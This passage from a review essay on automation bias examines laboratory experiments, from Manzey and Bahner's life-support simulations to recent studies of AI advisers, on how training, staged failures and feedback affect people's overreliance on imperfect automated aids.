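Professional pilots can make the same error. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, who gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The pilots made better decisions when the aid was correct, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though they could feel that the aircraft wasn't behaving as the aid indicated. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as naming the type of icing. Manzey and colleagues expected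 a similar difference between their own three aids but did not find one. Six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only named the fault, seven when it also listed the steps, and five when it carried them out. With groups that small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

### One early failure

Under the simple theory, operators should be more vulnerable after a long run of correct advice than after a short one, and encountering an error should protect them. Reichenbach and colleagues tested both predictions with 88 engineering students and the life-support task. Manzey and colleagues report the same experiment, with the same students and figures, as the second experiment in their 2012 paper, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

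The students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and then practised briefly with an aid that was always right. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. The students were in four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Each group then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. All the students expected five half-hour blocks, so none could guess when the session would end.

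The table gives the number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

An early failure did protect people. The difference between 20.4 and 4.5 percent is statistically significant, but by the researchers' own test it would not have been if one more student in the second row had made the error.

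The experimenters had warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, so the students in the second row gained something from the failure that they had not gained from the warning. Wickens's view that people learn more robustly from experience than from description would explain this. Like the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, this one provides little evidence about mediocre feedback, because any student who followed the first wrong diagnosis soon found out that it was wrong.

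The other prediction, that each correct diagnosis makes people a little more careless, failed. The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect on errors, and among students who had seen no earlier failure, those with the longer run of correct diagnoses made half as many errors as those with the shorter one. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively. Groups of 22 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The aid had also been right throughout the practice trials, so trust started fairly high and had limited room to grow. Manzey and colleagues add that such effects normally develop over months or years, while their longest sessions lasted about two hours.

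Trust ratings largely matched the theory's predictions. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Among those who saw an early failure, trust dropped at once, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and then slowly recovered. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. They seem to mean that trust returned to these students' own starting level, since their ratings never reached the other group's. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because on the schedule the researchers describe, the last rating before the second failure came after about 15 correct diagnoses.

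Students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings for the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had not, and the gap lasted the whole session. Checking did not decline in either group, although trust recovered in the first and rose in the second.

A student's trust rating is therefore a poor predictor of how much they will check later. Perhaps the early failure led students to adopt a full checking routine, which they kept up without thinking about how much they trusted the aid. Learned carelessness is the theory that people drop a precaution after skipping it without bad results. Such a habit is consistent with this theory, because students who never skip a check never experience skipping one safely. The habit is harder to explain if trust sets the level of checking from one moment to the next.

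### Readings opened but not taken in

The two groups differed by only about five percentage points in checking but more than fourfold in errors. Incomplete checking explains only some of those errors.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. During the earlier correct diagnoses, the students who later missed the error had spent as long on each reading as those who later caught it. When the aid was wrong, students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual.

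Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the second group had looked at the numbers without processing them. They thought confusion was unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. They also doubted that students had noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, since that too should have taken extra time. However, noticing could just as well have caused the time difference, because someone who sees that a reading doesn't fit will naturally look at it longer. This leaves open why others failed to see it. The researchers accepted that these data were not conclusive, which was one reason they ran the experiment with 88 students.

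The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis.

- Six had not opened everything they needed.
- Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen.
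- One had opened everything and reported the contradiction correctly, but followed the aid anyway. He could give no clear reason.

Three of the four students in the middle group said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal when it was in fact much lower. The flow would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right. So the students may have seen what they expected, or they may have taken in very little and inferred the answer from the diagnosis when the experimenter asked. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these possibilities because it tests what students remember a few moments later, not what they perceived at the time. Of the 77 students who caught the error, all but four could recall all the necessary readings they had opened, but the whole group had just used those readings to reject the diagnosis and so had more reason to remember them.

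Across the two experiments, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened every necessary reading. These numbers are small and come from one laboratory and one task, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Professionals may also fail to notice cues they look at. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator showing what their automated flight system was doing, but still made errors they would have avoided had they registered what it showed.

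Requiring operators to check the readings does not ensure that they will notice a contradiction. A rule that they must open every reading before confirming a diagnosis would have caught the six students with incomplete checks but not helped the other five, who had already opened the readings they needed. A supervisor who audited the click records would have found no fault with those five. Inattentive checking could also strengthen the loop between trust and experience, because an operator who opens the readings and notices no contradiction will think they have confirmed the diagnosis.

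It also limits what a normative checking score can show. The score meets Moray and Inagaki's objection by supplying a standard for how much an operator should look at, but it records only what was on the screen. A low score is fair evidence of complacency in a task like this one, but a high score is only weak evidence that the operator was paying attention.

### Missing a cue without trusting the machine

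Human factors researchers often treat missed cues as the operator's fault. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that words like "complacency" and "overreliance" encourage this, and that designers who blame the operator will turn to training when the cause lies elsewhere. Their main example is breast screening. A specialist, called a reader, examines X-rays and decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. A computer tool marks areas that may show cancer. The designers meant these marks only to draw the reader's attention, and left the reader to judge what each area contained.

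In the case study by Alberdi and colleagues, the tool reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others. It could mislead readers even though they said they distrusted it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen, drawing partly on the case study and partly on earlier research. They present their account as incomplete, and some of its steps are conjecture.

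One explanation is that false marks take up readers' time. A sensitive tool marks many harmless features, and readers tend to feel that they have to explain each mark before dismissing it, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A reader could then miss an unmarked cancer because they spent too much effort on the tool's output, which is close to the opposite of accepting it uncritically. A reader may also miss a cancer that the tool marked correctly, because the mark sits among a cluster of obviously false ones and the reader doesn't trust it.

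A reader can also notice a suspicious feature but require stronger evidence than before to recall the patient. Suppose a clinic can handle 50 recalls for every 1,000 women screened, and a reader working without the tool uses all 50. With the tool, its marks persuade her to recall 15 women she would otherwise have sent home. To stay within the limit, she sends home 15 others who have borderline features but no marks. If three of the 15 added women and one of the 15 dropped women have cancer, the clinic finds two more cancers overall, but the reader sends home a woman whose cancer she saw and would previously have followed up. These figures are invented, but Alberdi and colleagues make the same general point, that a tool can help on average while moving risk from some patients to others.

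When a cancer is hard to see and there is no better source of information, readers may also rely on the absence of a prompt from the tool, even if they don't think the tool is any good. Something similar may have happened to Skitka's students, who underestimated their aid and still missed the events it did not report. Alberdi and colleagues mention a proposal by Wickens and Dixon that would apply to both cases. Operators who know an aid is imperfect may still choose to depend on it to save their attention for other work.

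The best safeguard depends on which of these causes is at work. One option is to make readers record a provisional decision before they see the tool's marks, so that they cannot skip the search. This should help if readers search less because they expect the tool to find things for them. It may do little if they have raised their threshold, and if the problem is lack of time, the extra step could make it worse.

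## Laboratory experiments on training: what happens when some failures are left out

An experimenter can test whether partial training causes overreliance by giving two groups the same machine and displays but leaving one kind of failure out of one group's practice. Bahner and colleagues came closest to doing this, with 24 engineering students performing the life-support task.

### Two missed alarms in practice

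The students came for two four-hour sessions on different days. On the first day they all learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The aid announced and correctly diagnosed all ten for half the students, while for the other half it gave no alert for two and correctly diagnosed the other eight. The experimenters told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it, so the experiment compares students who had only heard about failures with students who had also experienced one kind.

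All the students then took the same 100-minute test. The aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed the instructions for detecting faults, which left 23. They counted an unannounced fault as missed if the student had not switched on the alarm mode before a cabin reading left its target range.

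| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute between alarms | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed fault 10 (no alarm) | 80% (8 of 10) | 18.2% (2 of 11) |
| Missed fault 13 (no alarm) | 22.2% (2 of 9) | 18.2% (2 of 11) |

Bahner and colleagues give only percentages for the missed faults, but only the small counts shown in brackets match those percentages. Two students are therefore missing from the results for fault 10 and three from those for fault 13, and the researchers don't explain why. By the researchers' own test, the difference at fault 10 would still be statistically significant if one more of the warned-only students had caught the fault, but not if two more had.

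The experiment also measured how much students checked before anything went wrong, which a test of overreliance needs. During the first nine faults, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings between alarms. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it looks small compared with the difference in missed faults. Students who caught fault 10 also did not check measurably more overall than those who missed it. Counting clicks can't distinguish a sensible round of the tanks from repeatedly opening the same graph, so the students may have differed in how they checked as well as how much.

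Students who experienced missed alarms in the practice session also had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on these records every 20 minutes. Bahner and colleagues describe this log only for that group. Keeping it could have taught students to look for faults themselves, whatever they thought of the aid. If both groups had kept a log, the experiment would have better isolated the effect of the missed alarms.

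By fault 13 the warned-only students had caught up. They apparently learned from one missed alarm during the test what the others had learned in practice. This fits the finding by Reichenbach and colleagues that failures experienced while using an aid change trust and checking more than correct recommendations do. The effect of the omission in training was therefore short-lived, and it would matter little where missing one fault does little harm. But each operator has to learn the lesson separately. If 100 newly trained operators each met one unannounced fault, then at the rates in this experiment they would miss about 80 faults after the incomplete training and 18 after the fuller one.

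To catch up, the students also had to discover that they had missed something. They presumably did in the life-support task, because the cabin drifted out of range. If a missed fault had produced no visible effect, the warned-only students would have had no reason to change, and the gap in their training might have kept affecting them. Mediocre feedback could prolong the effects of partial training in this way, though this experiment cannot confirm it.

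### Protection against one kind of failure

Neither group had seen a wrong diagnosis during practice. When the aid misdiagnosed fault 14, 74 percent of the students sent the wrong repair order, and the rate was almost the same in both groups. Practice with missed alarms apparently did not make students less likely to follow wrong advice.

This comparison is imperfect because the warned-only students had already met two missed alarms in the test itself by fault 14, so the groups differed only in whether they had met two missed alarms or four. The students' behaviour during the first nine faults, when the aid was still working perfectly, is better evidence. The groups did not differ there either, and students opened an average of 60 percent of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, whichever training they had received.

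All the students had worked with an aid that had just failed to announce a fault, yet about three-quarters accepted its next diagnosis, which was wrong. They did not apply whatever they had learned from the missed alarms to the diagnoses.

Thorough checking helped students catch the wrong diagnosis. During the first nine faults, students who later caught it had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for students who later followed it. Practice with missed alarms didn't lead students to open more of these readings. Thorough checking wasn't always enough, since about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that would have exposed it.

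Bahner and colleagues had expected the protection to be narrow because of an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), in which some students practised with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses. Those students later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they checked no more than the others between alarms. This second finding came from an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a test of a prediction made in advance. The missed-alarm experiment was designed to follow up this finding.

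Each experiment helps explain why the other found no increase in one kind of checking. In 2006, practice with wrong diagnoses made students check diagnoses more. That makes it unlikely that the later missed-alarm experiment found no such increase because this checking is hard to change or because the score is too crude to show a change. The missed-alarm experiment showed that training can increase checking between alarms, so the lack of an increase in 2006 probably had something to do with the kind of failure the students practised.

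Even so, the claim that protection doesn't spread rests on the researchers finding no significant differences, and real differences are easy to miss in small groups. If nine of 12 warned-only students had followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with four of 11 in the other group, the benefit would have been worthwhile but not statistically significant. Bahner and colleagues also acknowledge a contrary result by Muir and Moray (1996), who found that distrust does spread between separate functions of a system. The safest reading is that practice with one kind of failure protects much better against that kind than against others.

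Bahner and colleagues explain the pattern by functional specificity, meaning that the students' trust in the alarm fell while their trust in the diagnoses did not. This is plausible, but they took all their measures from the computer's log and report no trust ratings. The students might instead have learned to scan the tanks routinely when nothing was happening. That wouldn't help them catch a wrong diagnosis, because a diagnosis has to be checked after an alarm.

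Under either explanation, a trainer would have to include both kinds of failure, but the explanations differ on how long the effect of training should last. If training works by lowering trust, its effect should fade as the operator sees the machine perform well, whereas if it works by teaching a routine, the effect could last longer. In the missed-alarm experiment, neither group's checking changed measurably over the first nine faults, but those faults covered little more than an hour.

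### A week later

The students trained and were tested in the same session, so the missed alarms were still fresh in their minds. Real operators may work for months before they encounter a failure they practised handling.

In a later experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant. Some used automation that detected, diagnosed and repaired every fault correctly. Others used automation that either detected faults but diagnosed them wrongly or failed to detect them. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test in which the automation missed one fault and misdiagnosed another.

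People who had practised with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they met a wrong diagnosis. This result, from a test held some time after training, agrees with the Berlin experiments. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more automation bias errors than missed faults did. If a trainer has time to include only one kind of failure, these results favour the wrong diagnosis, at least where operators will meet both kinds about equally often and the consequences are similar.

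Different kinds of training produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. People seem to have adjusted their trust fairly quickly to match what they saw the machine do. If so, operators whose training gave them a false impression could correct it at work, provided that the machine's failures are visible there. But a few staged failures in training may not keep operators wary for years.

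### Describing the errors instead of staging them

Staging failures takes time and a simulator that can produce them, so a trainer might prefer to explain the danger instead. Skitka tested this approach in another experiment in the NASA report, using the same tracking and gauge-monitoring task as before. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, making 48 crews of each size. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives over four trials.

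The experimenters gave every crew much the same warning about the aid as in the earlier experiment, then varied the instructions. They told some crews that they could check the aid's directives and others that they had to. They briefed the remaining crews on people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and instructed these crews to verify every directive. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with each directive.

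Skitka reports that crews told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Crews told they must check followed 3.31, and crews given the briefing followed 2.59. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member made a difference.

The benefit of the briefing is less certain than Skitka's report suggests. She gives an F ratio (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of 12.80 for the effect of training, but her means and standard deviations imply a ratio of only about 3.8 if the three groups were the same size. At that ratio, crews who were briefed still did better than crews told they could check, but their advantage over crews told they must check could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that explaining the errors adds anything to a firm order to verify.

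Even the crews that did best, those given the briefing, followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. They had just heard about commission errors and had orders to verify every directive, which they could do by looking at another part of the same screen.

None of the instructions affected omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and 51 percent of participants missed at least one. This is evidence against replacing practice with explanation, because the briefing had specifically told crews to monitor the system when the aid was silent. One possible reason is that a directive reminds people to verify it, but to catch an unannounced event they must remember on their own to check the gauges while attending to a moving target.

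Bahner and colleagues, by contrast, did reduce omission errors by having students experience missed alarms. The experiments differ too much to show that people learn from experiencing failures and not from hearing about them. For example, Skitka's students had a more demanding tracking task and much less practice. The comparison within the Berlin experiment is fairer, since all the students heard a warning and only some experienced missed alarms, but that warning was general. A stronger test would compare practice with missed alarms to a detailed briefing on them, using the same task.

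### Preventing errors and reducing them

These results seem to conflict with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey co-authored both that 2010 review and the papers on the Berlin experiments, so he must have known that training had changed what students did.

The conflict mostly disappears if "prevented" means eliminated, because no training in these experiments eliminated the errors, even when people were tested soon afterwards. About one student in five still missed an unannounced fault after practising with missed alarms, and Skitka's briefed crews followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. Practice with wrong diagnoses improved checking in 2006, but Bahner and colleagues don't say that it reduced the number of wrong diagnoses students followed.

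Training can reduce missed faults, and the review's statement does not rule this out. The fall from 80 to 18 percent in this small experiment is large, even if the true effect is probably smaller. The review's statement also covers training in general, so it groups together methods with quite different results. Telling people to verify did little in Skitka's experiment, whereas letting people experience a particular failure helped them catch that failure. For an employer choosing between written instructions and simulator practice, this difference is more useful to know than the fact that neither fully solves the problem.

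Training may also fail because operators are too busy, as the review's emphasis on attention suggests. A crew occupied with tracking has no more time to look at the gauges after learning about omission errors. Staged failures might help by persuading the crew to give up a little tracking accuracy, but a less demanding job or a more visible gauge could help more.

### How many failures to include

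Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each automated function and the ways it could fail, which could take many hours. In their experiment, they spent an hour on ten faults to show students two examples of one kind of failure. If an aid had four functions, and each could fail by staying silent, giving a wrong answer or responding late, there would be 12 kinds of failure. At the same rate, practising them all would take 12 hours and would still leave out failures that nobody had thought of.

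This estimate depends on how broad a "kind of failure" is. Someone who has seen the alarm miss a leaking valve may become more alert to every fault the alarm could miss, or may mainly watch for leaking valves. Bahner and colleagues don't report whether the unannounced faults in the test resembled those in training, so their results fit both possibilities. If seeing the alarm miss one fault protects only against that fault, complete training is impossible for any complicated machine.

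Teaching people how a machine works might prepare them for a wider range of failures. In an experiment on autopilots, people who explored the system with guidance were better than other trainees at identifying the failure in six test scenarios. They also chose the most suitable remaining autopilot mode faster than a control group. But the scenarios asked them to diagnose a failure, so they already knew something was wrong. An operator relying on an alarm that fails to sound would first have to suspect a problem.

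These experiments also leave part of the claim about partial training untested, because that claim covers situations as well as failure types. A machine may be excellent in most conditions and poor in one, and an operator who knows which one can concentrate their checks there. Students in the Berlin experiments could not learn such a pattern, because nothing about the situation indicated when the aid was likely to fail. They could respond only by checking more all the time. To test training about situations, an experimenter would have to make an aid unreliable under some recognisable condition, let only one group practise in that condition, and see whether that group checked more when the condition returned and less when it passed. If the group checked more throughout, it would have become more cautious without learning when caution was needed.

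### Too little reliance

Extra checking is an improvement only if it is worth the effort. In the life-support task it takes time from the side tasks, but Bahner and colleagues don't report whether students who checked more did worse on them. Staged failures also make a reliable machine seem less reliable than it is. During practice, the aid missed two faults in ten. A trainee who expected the same from an alarm that misses one fault in 1,000 would overestimate the chance of a miss by a factor of 200, and might waste a lot of effort checking it or stop using it.

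Narrow protection is an advantage here. Students who had experienced missed alarms did not start verifying every diagnosis, so their caution stayed close to the function that had failed. If distrust had spread to the whole aid, as Muir and Moray's finding suggests it can, staging a few missed alarms in training might have made students distrust correct diagnoses.

In *Training People to Use Automation*, Barnett of the US Army Research Institute proposes introducing failures late in training to avoid disuse. He was concerned both about people who never learn to use a system properly and about people who depend on it too much. He describes a military commander who had received only rudimentary training on an automated command system and preferred paper maps. The commander started using the system when his unit drove beyond the area his maps covered.

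Barnett would therefore begin by showing trainees how the system makes a hard or tedious job easier, leaving failures out of this phase. Instructors would not pretend that the system is perfect, and would tell anyone who asks that they will cover malfunctions later. Trainees would then learn more of its functions. Instructors would wait until trainees have come to depend on the system before introducing its limits and common failures, preferably through hands-on practice. Refresher training would then maintain the skills that people use least and forget most easily.

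He also warns that people who tend to over-rely on automation may become complacent if they train only with systems that always work. His own sequence starts this way, so it depends on trainees reaching the later phase. If an employer cuts the course short, or puts trainees to work once they have learned the basic functions, they will have gained confidence in the system without having that confidence corrected. They would then be much like the warned-only students in Berlin, who knew that the aid could fail but had never seen it happen.

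Barnett based his proposed sequence on earlier research and did not test it against other sequences. The Berlin students encountered missed alarms within their first hour with the aid and could not abandon it, so their results can't show whether early failures drive people away. An experiment could test this by letting trainees choose between the aid and manual work, varying when they encounter the failures, and recording both the errors they miss and the correct advice they ignore.

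## Experiments on feedback: what operators learn when errors are shown late, rarely or not at all

To test the feedback claim directly, an experimenter would train two groups of operators on the same machine, telling one group about every error promptly and the other late, rarely or never. Few researchers have come close to this design. Most have changed feedback along with something else, compared separate studies, or given all operators the same imperfect feedback and observed their reactions.

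### An aid that errs half as often

In the early 2000s, Dzindolet and colleagues ran experiments in which students looked at pictures of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid gave its own answer. Many students ignored the aid even after learning that it erred half as often as they did.

Suppose a student gets 20 of 100 pictures wrong and the aid gets 10 wrong. A student who can't tell which of the aid's answers are wrong would halve their errors by adopting all of them. The students knew whether they or the aid did better, yet many relied on the aid too little. Accurate feedback about a machine's overall record evidently doesn't guarantee that people will use the machine well.

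Dzindolet and colleagues reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) that students at first expected an automated aid to be reliable, but came to distrust even a reliable aid after seeing it make errors. Explaining why the aid might err led students to trust it and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

The high initial trust supports the feedback claim, because an operator who expects a good machine and never sees it fail has no reason to revise that expectation. The later distrust is harder to reconcile with the claim, since seeing errors made students trust the aid less than they should have. Perhaps people notice an aid's mistakes mostly on pictures they find easy, where a mistake looks especially foolish, while they make their own mistakes on pictures that would confuse anyone. If so, explaining an error may excuse it, so that people discount it whether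 or not it is likely to happen again.

### Comparing studies with and without feedback

Researchers who study AI advisers have mostly left feedback out of their experiments. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI systems working together on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that the participants had too little chance to learn in which cases the AI was right.

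Six of the researchers coded the 370 effect sizes in those studies, with two coding each one independently. They recorded, among other things, whether participants had practice trials, how many decisions they made, and whether they received outcome feedback. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and these supplied 98 of the effect sizes.

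Berger and colleagues then compared "synergy", the difference in performance between the human-AI combination and whichever of the two did better alone. They measured it in Hedges' *g*, where 0.3 means the combination did roughly 0.3 standard deviations better. The table gives their estimates, with 95 percent credible intervals in brackets. An "explanation" in the table is information about how the AI arrived at its answer.

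| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback makes a difference is weak. The Bayes factor is 2.4, meaning the results are 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. Where the AI explained its answers, the evidence is strong, with a Bayes factor of 21. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. Without feedback, an explanation may make every answer look well founded, much as explanations raised unwarranted trust among Dzindolet's students.

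But none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks, participants or AI systems, and any of these could account for the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues found, for example, that human-AI combinations do better when people outperform the AI. Berger and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, adding each study characteristic from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes it less likely that any one of these characteristics explains the difference, but several together still might, or one that nobody recorded. The strongest result, for studies with both feedback and explanations, is also based on just 24 effect sizes from a handful of publications.

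The comparison provides little evidence about overreliance in particular, because a combination can do badly when people accept wrong advice or when they reject right advice, and *g* doesn't distinguish the two. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned to align with an AI that performed better than they did, provided they had informative signals. So some of the benefit of feedback may have come from people trusting the AI more.

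The comparison also can't show much about slow or infrequent feedback, because participants received feedback after every trial in 94 of the 98 cases that included it, and every 30 trials in the other four. All 370 effect sizes came from artificial settings in which people had only one task. In the monitoring experiments, competing demands on participants' attention lowered detection, so feedback may help less when operators are busy.

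### Feedback and money together

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answers with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles, many of which had a tempting wrong answer. Participants with access to a chatbot could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

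In the second experiment, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong. Participants who had unlimited time and opened the chat followed 80.3 percent of its right answers and 74.6 percent of its wrong ones. A 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback. The first two rows of the table include only the puzzles on which participants used the chatbot.

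| | Neither | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved a puzzle with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants who got the bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as much wrong advice, but still accepted more than half of it. Because the same people got both, the experiment cannot show whether feedback alone would have helped. The feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable, but the bonus also gave them a reason to think harder.

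The last row of the table suggests that much of the improvement came from people thinking harder. On the one puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, the bonus and feedback raised accuracy by almost 22 points. Knowing more about the chatbot could not have helped with that puzzle. This doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus either, because people who learn that their first answers were wrong may start to take more care.

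Participants given feedback followed slightly more of the chatbot's right advice, which suggests that feedback did not simply lower their trust in it. We would expect this result if they worked out more of the puzzles themselves and could therefore recognise both good and bad answers. This is encouraging, but it shows that they judged individual answers better, not that feedback corrected excessive trust in general. Operators who lack the knowledge to judge individual answers might benefit much less.

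The participants also had little time to learn. They each worked on about seven puzzles, and the published averages imply that the chatbot was right on about half of those where it was available. Even so, the results of participants who used it at least twice still depended heavily on whether it was right. With the bonus and feedback, they solved 84.8 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 40.6 percent when it was wrong, a gap of about 44 points, compared with about 50 for similar participants who got neither.

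Participants were more confident when the chatbot was available, averaging 82.2 percent compared with 77.5 percent without it. Their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so it was little help in noticing the chatbot's errors.

A clean test would need four groups: bonus alone, feedback alone, both, and neither. Looking at how behaviour changed over the session could also help. Participants answer the first puzzle before receiving any feedback, so an advantage there would have to come from the money or from expecting feedback. If the advantage then grew, that would suggest participants were learning.

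### A result at the end of seven decisions

Operators often make a series of decisions before they see a result, and then have to work out which decision caused it. Puzzles differ because each has a single answer, and people can learn within seconds whether they got it right.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval battle game. Twenty-six people each played six games. In each game, the player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes to protect their own carrier and damage the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. The player made the decision, and saw a final score at the end of the game.

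The defence adviser favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored higher when they sent them later and gradually. Attack timing affected the score less. After a bad game, players who had attacked early, as the attack adviser recommended, often switched to attacking late, many of them without changing how they defended. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy and struggled to work out which adviser had misled them.

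If this is right, the same bad score led players to rely too much on the defence adviser and to turn away from the attack adviser. Their overall trust in AI could have stayed the same. They made a mistake of functional specificity by doubting the wrong function.

The evidence for this is thin. Every player got the final score at the end, so there was no comparison group with prompt feedback on each decision. A running score was also on the screen throughout, so feedback was only partly delayed. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in strategy, but a player who attacks later after a defeat may just want to keep some aircraft in reserve. They had asked players after each game to rate their trust in each adviser and to describe its mistakes, which would have been more direct evidence, but they based their analysis on players' actions and scores.

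Some players did seem to suspect the right cause. Those who had defended the way the defence adviser favoured changed their overall strategy after bad games much more often than the most defensive players did. So although some corrections were misdirected, the results don't show that most players blamed the wrong adviser.

The scores would have been misleading even if players had seen them sooner. The researchers used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the medium and hard games. Since players tended to score higher in easy games, anyone who judged the advisers by score could have concluded that the poorly trained ones were better. An operator who uses a weak aid on quiet days and a good one in emergencies could make the same mistake. People can learn how good a machine is from outcomes only to the extent that the outcomes depend on the machine rather than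 on the difficulty of the job.

### Feedback that depends on luck

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested how people react to good and bad results that reveal almost nothing about their source. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 810, excluding the fastest and slowest. Each person saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and decided each time whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Some learned that the sequences came from an AI model's stock-market predictions, and others that they came from a human forecaster's predictions or dice rolls.

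When the AI's sequence contained mostly failures, slightly more than 20 percent of the AI group expected a success, compared with about 80 percent when it contained mostly successes. The shift was about as large for human forecasters but smaller for dice, from roughly 40 to 65 percent. So a visible record of errors can change what people expect of a machine, even if they see only eight outcomes.

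The researchers then told participants how many of their 24 decisions had been correct. Many of the sequences had occurred more than once in the researchers' data, sometimes followed by a success and sometimes by a failure. The researchers chose which occurrences to use so that the most popular answers were mostly right in one version and mostly wrong in another, and randomly assigned each participant to one. In the AI group, participants got an average of 16.5 decisions right in the favourable version and 8 in the unfavourable one. Everyone then chose whether to use an AI or a human source for one more sequence.

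In the AI group, 65 percent chose AI again after the favourable version and 47 percent after the unfavourable one. In the human group, 25 percent stayed with a human after the favourable version and 12 percent after the unfavourable one. Among the 535 people whose choices were tested, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they reacted to feedback.

Herold and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that feedback "does not meaningfully alter" people's choices between AI and human forecasters. Their planned test shows that people did not react more strongly to feedback after using one source than after using the other, which does not mean that feedback had no effect. In both groups, fewer people stayed with their source after a bad score, and this effect was statistically significant in an unplanned analysis. It was not significant when the researchers also controlled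 for the number of correct answers, but that number was the feedback, so controlling for it left little of its effect to detect.

Every group in the experiment received feedback, so it cannot show whether people would have chosen better without it. The score also measured how well participants had guessed, and only indirectly how good their source was. Still, participants acted on a difference that the researchers had assigned at random. Some left a source after bad luck or stayed with one after good luck, although luck gave them little reason to do either.

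About four in five participants in the group that had seen only dice chose AI. They had no earlier experience of either source in the experiment, so people started out favouring AI, at least for this task.

### Machines that report their own uncertainty

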